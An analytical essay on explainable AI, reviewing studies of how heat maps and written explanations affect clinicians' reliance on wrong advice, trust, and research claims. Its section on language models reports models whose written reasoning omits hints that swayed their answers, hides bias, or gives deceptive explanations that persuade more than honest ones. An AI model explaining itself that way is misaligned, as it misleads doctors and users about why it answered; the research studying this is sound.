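Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map on the chest X-ray.

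Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. That should have warned the clinicians, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. This result is hard to reconcile with the promise that doctors will catch a model's errors if they can see which parts of an image it used.

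A smaller experiment had the opposite result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists in Milan each read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with advice and heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicious findings. Without heat maps, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations when the advice came before their own reading and 33.9% when it came after. With heat maps, they followed 17.8% and 17.2%.

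Halving the errors would be a large benefit, but the heat maps may not have caused all of it. The radiologists used them in the last phase, after they had already practised with the AI. The researchers also changed the recommendation rather than the model, so the heat map probably still matched the model's original answer, and a radiologist might have noticed that it didn't fit the recommendation. When a model makes a real mistake, its heat map matches the mistaken answer, so radiologists don't have this clue.

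The type of explanation can also change how people respond to wrong advice. In a 2024 experiment in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice came with either a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the patient's X-ray, or a global one, which compared the image with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

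*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes this as evidence that local explanations improve accuracy, but they did so only when the advice was correct and in comparison with global explanations. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type was better than no explanation.

Other experiments had similarly mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found three in which explanations led clinicians to accept the AI's mistakes more often, and two in which explaining wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

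Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 imaging studies directly measured whether explanations protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. In one of the six, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. The two studies with good results used systems designed to prevent this. One system made the AI's advice harder to accept without thinking and the other presented contrasting explanations, neither of which an ordinary heat map does.

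### Trust, confidence and time

Explanations have increased doctors' trust in AI systems more reliably than they have improved doctors' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports a test of explanations written in terms familiar to dermatologists. Compared with AI that gave no explanations, these significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Their diagnostic accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly. A supplier could cite the experiment as evidence that explanations help adoption, but it is not good evidence that they improve diagnoses.

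Clinicians' trust in an AI system may depend only a little on its stated accuracy. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imagined AI systems. Explainability raised their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did, and a familiar interface raised it slightly more than explainability did. The ratio depends partly on how far apart the stated accuracies were. The participants also rated only descriptions of AI, so the ratings don't show what they would do with a real patient.

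Explanations don't always increase trust. Ten of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured attitudes such as trust, and explanations improved these in four, worsened them in three and had no effect in three. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes an earlier review that found clear and relevant explanations could increase trust but confusing ones could reduce it.

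Doctors' opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether it changes their decisions. In 2023 Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure for imagined patients with sepsis. The AI's suggested doses strongly influenced their choices, but adding an explanation of which patient data mattered did not influence them further. Doctors who rated the explanation as useful were no more likely to have changed their doses because of it. The experiment measured influence rather than accuracy because experts often disagree about the right dose.

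Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six types of AI output in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what they saw. A questionnaire that asks doctors whether an explanation is clear would not detect this overconfidence.

Suppliers sometimes also promise to save time. In the head-scan trial, according to Yesil, people read a scan 1.8 seconds faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The annotations helped people find bleeding but also gave them more to check. More accurate reading in the same time would still be worthwhile, but a hospital that bought the system to shorten its queues might be disappointed.

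### Do heat maps find the disease?

A heat map can show a radiologist where the disease is only if it highlights the right place. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested how accurately seven heat map methods located ten findings on chest X-rays. Radiologists first outlined the area that showed each finding, and the researchers measured how well the heat maps matched the outlines. A separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings, so that the heat maps could be compared with human performance.

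Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but every method did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are often the ones radiologists would most like help with. Nishanth Arun and colleagues had found in 2021 that eight heat-map methods were all worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained specifically for that task.

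In a study of prostate scans that Ud Din and colleagues include, radiologists trusted the AI less because its heat maps located lesions poorly. Their loss of trust may have been sensible or mistaken, because an AI can make a good prediction and still produce a bad heat map.

A heat map that misses the disease can still faithfully show what the model relied on, as with the model that relies on a chest drain. That matters to an engineer, but it matters less to a radiologist who only wants to know where the disease might be. A network trained to mark abnormalities is probably a better product for her. The Swedish mammography trial suggests that hospitals can use such marks well, whether or not they are called explanations.

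### Four replies to the poor results

Defenders of explainable AI can argue that researchers have tested the wrong explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that over 80% of 31 clinical evaluations used post-hoc methods, typically in small studies. The inventors of SHAP and Grad-CAM, two popular examples, did not design them for a doctor making a particular decision. Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts show more promise than heat maps, though the supporting studies are few and mostly weak.

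The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence that better designs would solve the problem. Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to people's performance. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review compared different explanations of individual predictions, and neither found a difference in clinicians' performance. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues rate this experiment as one of the more reliable. A supplier's new design may well be better, but the supplier would have to test it.

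Another reply is that doctors haven't learned to use explanations. Few people could read an X-ray without training, so it might be unfair to expect doctors to read a SHAP chart without training too. Jackson and colleagues found little evidence on general knowledge of AI, and in what they found, that knowledge either made no difference to clinicians' performance or made it worse. But weeks of practice with one tool, including feedback on its mistakes, are different from a lecture on AI and could still help doctors use explanations.

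Medical expertise may matter more than training in AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. But Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts and not other clinicians. Both results make sense, because a novice may need help finding the evidence but doesn't have the knowledge to judge a doubtful recommendation. So a hospital can't assume that a result with trainees will hold for its consultants.

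Another fair objection is that most of these experiments took place outside real care. Only two of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies were in working clinics. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with radiographers and students, participants used their own devices and saw images one at a time, and their accuracy was lower than expected. Hospital doctors have better screens and can examine the patient, but they also have less time and more interruptions, so it isn't obvious that explanations would help them more.

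Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that tested AI in a working emergency department. Forty-five physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while they treated patients. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, which shows that an accurate, explained prediction can leave a doctor's diagnosis unchanged. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the heat maps, because it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with predictions alone.

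The last reply is that explanations also help people whom these trials leave out. If an engineer uses a heat map to find that a model relies on chest drains, and corrects it before any doctor sees it, patients may benefit greatly. A trial that compares doctors using the corrected model with and without heat maps would miss this benefit, because the model is corrected in both conditions. This is a good reason not to judge explainable AI as a whole by these trials.

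But the claim that explanations help engineers find errors during development needs its own evidence. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separates this use from helping clinicians, and notes that other researchers have found explanations ineffective for finding spurious correlations of this sort. Even when engineers find errors this way, their success gives a hospital no reason to pay for heat maps on its doctors' screens.

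### Would more faithful explanations help more?

If faithfulness makes an explanation good for doctors, more faithful explanations should lead to better decisions. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Most compared an explanation with no explanation, or one format with another, and formats differ in much more than faithfulness.

In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers made up the AI's advice themselves, as did Prinster and colleagues. Such experiments can show how doctors react to explanations, but not whether faithful explanations improve their decisions, because there is no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

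The closest evidence comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who found that it made little difference whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. But they judged whether the explanation was medically correct, not whether it described how GPT-4 had reached its answer. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps gave a real clue that the biased models were using irrelevant information, but clinicians mostly failed to act on it. This suggests that showing doctors what a model relied on isn't enough if they don't recognise that it's irrelevant.

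A direct test would use one model and give every doctor the same advice. Two groups would see explanations that looked alike and were equally easy to read, but one set would be more faithful to the model on a measure the researchers had chosen in advance. A third group would see no explanation. The experiment would need many cases where the model was wrong, because faithfulness can help most in those cases. When the advice is right, a false but convincing explanation may persuade a doctor to accept it just as well as a true one.

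## Whether an explanation can win trust without deserving it

Suppliers of explainable AI promise trust more often than any other benefit, and a convincing explanation may well produce it. But if a false explanation can produce as much trust as a true one, a hospital can't take its doctors' trust as evidence that the explanations are good.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust in a system is warranted if it depends on how good the system is. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) takes a test of this from earlier work. If the system changes and people's trust in it doesn't, their trust was not warranted. Asking doctors once how much they trust a system can't show whether their trust would change if the system did.

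Researchers therefore often measure what people do. A doctor can follow advice or override it, and the advice can be right or wrong. In an invented example, a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Each cell shows how often the doctor follows or overrides the advice, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Follows the advice | Overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 patients) | 56 → 64 (appropriate) | 24 → 16 (under-reliance) |
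| Advice wrong (20 patients) | 14 → 16 (over-reliance) | 6 → 4 (appropriate) |

The doctor relies on the model appropriately for 62 patients without explanations and for 68 with them, but she is no better at noticing when the model is wrong. The number rises only because she follows 80% of all advice instead of 70%, whether or not the advice is right. A green tick beside every prediction might have had the same effect.

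In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

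Jessica Hullman pointed out another flaw in the table, as a definition, in the discussion under a 2023 blog post. Suppose a doctor knows that the model is right for 90% of patients like the one in front of her, and that she would be right for 70%. Following the model is sensible, but for one patient in ten it counts as over-reliance in the table. She could avoid this only if something warned her that the patient was an exception. An explanation deserves some trust if it gives such warnings, but not if it only makes her more willing to agree.

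### Explanations with nothing in them

The best-known evidence that people respond to empty explanations comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped.

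Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a mock nutrition app for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations about calories and the system's certainty.

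The group given real explanations and the group given empty ones mostly reported more trust than the group given none, and their ratings were similar to each other. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten people did in each of the other groups. Groups of ten are too small to prove much, and choosing lunch is a low-stakes decision. But Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise they can't tell whether the content of an explanation made the difference.

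Spillner and colleagues gave people explanations that were plausible but had no connection with the system. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, and then saw predictions from an AI that was right only half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these participants followed the AI's suggestions, and they were more critical of its performance, but they reported trusting it more. Only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire, so the trust result is fragile. If it holds, a supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations increase trust in its product, even though people follow the product's advice less often.

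A misleading explanation can also change what people believe. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate the truth of news headlines or trivia before and after an AI gave its verdict. Wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict. The trivia results need some caution because at least one published example has its labels reversed. The explanation labelled "deceptive" is that an aircraft's black box is orange, which is true.

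Other experiments suggest limits to this gullibility. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for a classifier that was right 97% of the time. People distrusted a classifier that was right 3% of the time whatever explanation they saw. But they could see its mistakes, whereas a doctor may not learn for months whether a prediction was right.

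Trust can also be too low. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation of an accurate but strange model could therefore make people trust the model less than it deserves. Trust also does not show that people understand the system. *GANterfactual* found that, among people without medical training, those who saw LIME's explanations trusted the system about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, but understood it significantly less well.

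### When experts misread correct explanations

Most of these participants were lay people, who might be easier to impress than experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists instead, watching 11 at work and surveying another 197. The study used two explanation tools, SHAP and one that plotted the curves of an interpretable model. That model adds up a separate effect for each input, so the charts showed exactly what it did.

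Kaur and colleagues planted faults in a dataset on people's incomes. For example, they replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38. The chart for age then showed a jump at 38, which should have made a data scientist suspicious. Some participants accepted it anyway, or thought of a reason why people of 38 might earn more. The researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

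This is a difficulty for the model-centred view. The chart was faithful, because the jump at 38 really was part of the model, and the participants had the training to read it. They still trusted the model more than it deserved. The chart could still be useful, since a more careful reader could have used it to find the fault. But a supplier can't establish that its customers' trust is warranted just by showing that its explanations are faithful.

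### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for what doctors should feel towards an AI system. Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it. Someone who relies on a lift will be annoyed if it stops, but won't feel betrayed. Trusting a doctor involves expecting her to care about her patients, but an AI system has no such motives. Hatherley worried that if patients came to depend on AI, relationships of trust in medicine would suffer.

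Andrea Ferrario and colleagues replied that trust doesn't have to be modeled on relations between people. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring of what makes it trustworthy.

The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", but it affects what suppliers can promise. If Hatherley is right, no explanation can make a system something that can be trusted, so suppliers who promise trust can only be promising reliance. If Ferrario and colleagues are right, trusting a system means checking it less. A doctor who examines every explanation for mistakes doesn't trust the system in their sense, and one who does trust it may have stopped reading the explanations.

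Atf and Lewis distinguish two ways of seeking trust. "Trust empowerment" gives people the information they need to decide how much to trust a system. "Trust enforcement" shows them information selected to make them trust the system. An explanation that a supplier has tuned to raise trust scores looks more like enforcement.

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) thinks the main question is when a doctor is justified in using an opaque system's output. Holm accepts that a good record of accuracy is sometimes enough, but not when doctor and patient have to decide together. In an example Holm takes from other philosophers, an AI ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why this operation should work better than the alternatives.

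The patient wants to know what the larger operation would do for her that a smaller one would not. Clinical evidence comparing the two might tell her, but a list of the inputs that raised the larger operation's ranking wouldn't, so the explanation she needs may not be an explanation of the model.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, has a more basic objection to treating an AI system like a colleague. When a surgeon gives her reasons for operating, she shows why it seemed right, given what she believes and cares about. Graff argues that a black-box model has no recognisable beliefs or concerns, so an explanation of it can describe causes but not reasons. For example, the note "high risk, mainly because of repeated admissions" sounds like a colleague's judgement but describes only a calculation. People who mistake causes for reasons may rely on the model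 too much.

### Opposed interests

The suppliers of explanations considered so far might be careless or mistaken, but they had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider suppliers that do have something to gain. They call a situation cooperative if everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, as when engineers look for faults in their own model, and adversarial if the supplier and the recipient have opposed interests. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may want to show that it discriminated against her, while the bank would like its decision to be hard to challenge.

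Their argument is that laws and guidelines call for explanations to build trust and to help people contest decisions or do better next time, and a false explanation is no good for any of these purposes. But a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason, and different methods and settings give different answers. In a standard dataset of loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank can therefore choose whichever defensible explanation suits it, and the applicant has no principled basis for objecting to the choice. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be designed to hide a model's real reasons.

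Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner doesn't solve the problem. Even to check that the bank's explanations fit its model, she would have to be able to run the model on cases she chose. But then she could test directly whether it treats men and women differently, and would not need the bank's explanations.

Trust between people is a poor guide to whether an AI system's explanations deserve trust, because the incentives can differ. A human expert has a reason to be honest, since being caught giving false explanations could lose her the trust of people she will deal with again. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan may never hear from the applicant again, so it may have less reason to make sure its explanation is true.

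The argument is convincing for regulators, who should test the model themselves if they can, but less so for applicants, who can't run the model and still need to know what counted against them. Three years later the EU's highest court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which rules out invented reasons but not selective ones. A regulator could limit this selectivity by fixing the method and the comparison in advance, for example by requiring lenders to compare each applicant with someone who only just qualified. The lender would still choose the model, which can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions, and SHAP explained the two models differently even in a case where their predictions matched.

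Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", and expect a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer to want its explanations to help doctors. That seems right for the diagnosis itself, which the patient, the doctor and the company all want to be correct. Interests are less clearly aligned before the sale, when the company has a reason to demonstrate whichever heat maps look most impressive, and after the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital sends the 34% patient home and she dies. The hospital may prefer an explanation that makes its decision look reasonable, while her family wants to know what the doctors overlooked.

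### What language models say about themselves

For many patients and doctors, an AI explanation is now text that a language model has written about its own answer. The model generates this text like any other, and nothing guarantees that it matches how the model reached the answer.

Researchers can test such explanations by changing the question. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model is given a statement that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and its explanation is that this seems generous. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model's judgement changes, the word must have influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

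Anthropic's researchers used a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the hints were artificial.

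A doctor can easily give a chatbot a hint without meaning to. Suppose she describes a patient's symptoms and adds that she suspects pneumonia. The chatbot agrees and lists the cough, the fever and the X-ray as its reasons. If her suspicion swayed the answer and the chatbot doesn't say so, she will mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues compared the concepts that most affected a language model's answers with the concepts its explanations mentioned. They used another language model to rewrite the questions realistically, for example by changing a patient's symptoms. They found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer to a medical question, and that some hid the influence of bias on answers to questions about social stereotypes.

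*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts its answer supposedly relied on. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and the researchers suspect that many correct answers come from shortcuts, with explanations generated afterwards.

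This test is probably too harsh. Two pieces of medical evidence can each be enough on their own, like the bankruptcy and the unpaid court judgment in the credit example, so removing one changes nothing. Correct answers often have several pieces of evidence behind them, so we would expect them to stay the same when one is removed. The test is also noisy, since rewording a question without changing its content altered the models' answers about 22% of the time on average, almost as often as removing a supposedly important concept. The study gives doctors a good reason not to take a model's stated reasons at face value, but it doesn't show that three quarters of those reasons are false.

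Other recent results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict how it will behave. They did for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. With the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But the paper also describes a highly misleading explanation from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more capable models of its time. So explanations that are informative on average can still mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

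It is not clear how fast the problem will shrink as models improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, and checked whether it did. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, size made no consistent difference. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

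A supplier can still check the self-made edits, like other counterfactuals, by running the model again, and can discard the false ones before a doctor reads them. A fluent paragraph about why the model flagged the case is much harder to check.

### What readers' approval measures

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people respond to this kind of text. They showed science and mathematics problems to 125 people who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person judged whether eight answers from R1, half of them wrong, were correct. The explanations differed between groups.

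| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, R1's written reasoning made people more likely to accept right answers and made almost no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones. This result is more favourable to written reasoning than the study's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of four points means about four judgements.

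Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For R1's own reasoning, 56.5% of responses were positive. Arguments in favour of the answer were rated highest, at 83% positive, although a different model had written them after R1 had finished. Participants judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found R1's own reasoning helpful, and 66.7% when they didn't.

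Other experiments suggest that approval is a poor test. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded people without experience of AI to accept the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation of why a product review was fake or genuine. Their 166 participants strongly preferred these explanations to highlighted words and rated them higher for trust, but the researchers didn't test whether the explanations were faithful. Participants' ratings for trust, understanding and satisfaction were so closely related that they may have measured little more than general liking.

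These results count against the simplest user-centred view, that an explanation is good if its readers approve of it. They count less against Hullman and colleagues' version, which scores people's decisions rather than their approval. The results also don't show that correctness is enough, since a correct explanation that readers can't use gives them no better grounds for trust than an empty one. Many readers would have found R1's written reasoning unhelpful even if it had been a perfect record of the model's calculation, just as Kaur's data scientists misread charts that were exactly right.

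In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against R1's answer. Such arguments may be what a doctor needs most when a chatbot gives her a diagnosis, because they offer reasons to doubt it as well as to believe it. They didn't describe how R1 had reached its answer, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were faithful to its reasoning. The advantage over seeing no explanation was only about seven wrong answers in 100, and confirming it would take a much larger experiment with clinicians.

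## Whether the way explanations are sold changes how the research should be judged

One argument against the model-centred view starts from the market for explanations:

- Premise 1: Companies sell explanations of AI models for use in high-stakes decisions, such as diagnoses and loans.
- Premise 2: We should judge anything that companies sell for a purpose by how well it serves that purpose.
- Premise 3: The explanations on sale come from research in explainable AI.
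- Conclusion: We should not judge research in explainable AI only by whether its explanations describe the model correctly.

Companies sell explanations for medical and regulatory decisions, and many of these use published methods such as SHAP. It is reasonable to judge a product by its purpose. But the argument draws a conclusion about research without a premise that researchers are responsible for what other people sell.

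A proof about Shapley values doesn't get worse when a company builds it into a product for hospitals. Similarly, suppose a chemist works out the structure of a molecule, and a drug company sells the molecule as a treatment for asthma. If the treatment fails, the company has misled its patients, but the structure is still right and the chemist has done nothing wrong.

### Who owes the evidence

A defender of the model-centred view can therefore argue that researchers have to show that their explanations describe the model, and that anyone who promises more has to show that the promise holds. EU law largely divides responsibility this way, placing duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them rather than on the inventors of explanation methods such as SHAP.

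Martens and colleagues put part of the burden of judging explanations on buyers. They call the harms that bad explanations can cause "caveats", after *caveat emptor*, the principle that buyers must judge the quality of goods for themselves. A hospital could test whether its doctors decide better with an explanation, but it often has too little access to the supplier's model to check whether the explanation is true.

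Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, propose a technical version of this division. Their example is security cameras outside a bank, which record hundreds of hours of good video. A detective may need only the three seconds that show one suspect, and which three seconds matter depends on the investigation. In the proposed design, one part of a system produces information about the model, and another selects and arranges it for a particular person. Only the second part has to be user-centred.

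But a developer who chooses what to record also partly decides what anyone can find out later. If the developer stores Shapley values for the invented hospital's patients, for example, those values don't show what the model would have predicted without the kidney result. Whoever builds the record therefore needs at least a rough idea of the questions people will ask, although they don't need a trial with doctors to get one.

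The division also matters less when one organisation does both jobs, as Wells Fargo did with its method for choosing the reasons for refusing credit.

### Papers that make the promise themselves

If the chemist writes that her molecule treats asthma, she needs evidence about patients, whether or not anyone ever sells the molecule. Critics can make the same point about researchers who justify their work by citing medicine, trust or regulation.

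Papers that justify explainable AI by medical need, regulation or trust are easy to find. *Explainable AI* (2024), on what makes a good explanation in healthcare, calls explainable AI "urgently needed" in that field and cites a right to explanation under the GDPR, which it describes more broadly than the regulation does. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also calls its subject urgent because of that right. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) quotes several publications that appeal to trust, including one from 2018 that says, "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability".

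A paper can give a goal as the reason for its research without claiming to have achieved it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives its authors. The checklist requires a paper's claims to match its results, but it allows authors to mention aspirational goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not achieve them.

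That seems the right distinction, but authors can easily blur it. Suppose a paper opens with doctors' need to trust AI, presents a new kind of heat map for chest X-rays and ends with faithfulness scores. It never states that the heat map helps doctors, but many readers will assume that it does. Under the NeurIPS rule, the authors should add that they haven't tested whether it does.

A better version of the original argument therefore leaves out the market:

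- Premise 1: Anyone who claims that an explanation does something owes evidence that it does.
- Premise 2: Some papers in explainable AI claim that their explanations help people make decisions or trust a system appropriately.
- Premise 3: Tests of the model alone can't provide that evidence.
- Conclusion: We can't judge those papers by the model alone.

This version is much harder to reject. It applies to a paper that promises trust but not to a purely mathematical one, regardless of whether companies sell the method.

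### From interpretability to trust

Renftle and colleagues explain how researchers can come to promise trust without testing for it. They find that many publications share the same reasoning, usually unstated, that a model lacks a capability such as interpretability or transparency, that an algorithm supplies it by producing explanations, and that the explanations then help to achieve a goal such as trust.

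The capability is usually vague, because researchers don't agree on what makes a model interpretable. The step from the capability to the goal is also weak, because explainability is neither enough for trust nor necessary for it. Suppose a bank employee understands perfectly why a model refused a loan and explains it to the applicant. Renftle and colleagues point out that the explanation may still not convince her. She might also trust the model without any explanation, because of its past performance or the reputation of the people who recommend it.

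A researcher could support a claim about trust with an experiment. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME, one of Renftle and colleagues' examples, has "trust" in its title and reports experiments in which people did tasks such as choosing between models. Whatever their quality, these experiments were an attempt to support the claim. The reasoning is much worse when researchers measure only how well an explanation fits the model and then conclude that people will trust it.

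Renftle and colleagues want researchers to make more modest promises. They list seven questions that a curious user might ask about a spam filter and consider which ones current algorithms can help to answer. They conclude that the algorithms can answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent a model as a simple function of inputs that people can understand. This is close to a model-centred account of what the algorithms do, and it doesn't settle whether the answers are useful to the user.

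### What researchers claim and what they test

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried to measure what the field does. They collected 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. A language model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed:

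| What the paper claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| To propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| To show a practical effect, such as finding a model's errors | 76% |
| To test whether explanations were faithful | 56% |
| To include a user study | 11% |
| To define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have been developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. The figures also suggest that machine-learning researchers mostly test explanations in line with the model-centred view, regardless of what they write in their introductions.

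But the survey doesn't show how many papers broke a promise, because it had no question about whether a paper cited medicine, trust or regulation. The 76% may overstate the number of promises to users, since the question gave debugging, better model performance and finding spurious correlations as examples, and researchers can often test these without doctors or patients.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to people. They exempt research that studies the inside of models for scientific understanding, which is the work the basic-science argument defends. About 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, so some of the papers without user studies probably had no reason to run one.

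The survey has other limits. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. Around half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, which usually need no separate test of faithfulness, so the survey doesn't show that 44% of the papers skipped a test they needed. It also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, on computer vision and on language processing, about a fifth of the papers included a user study.

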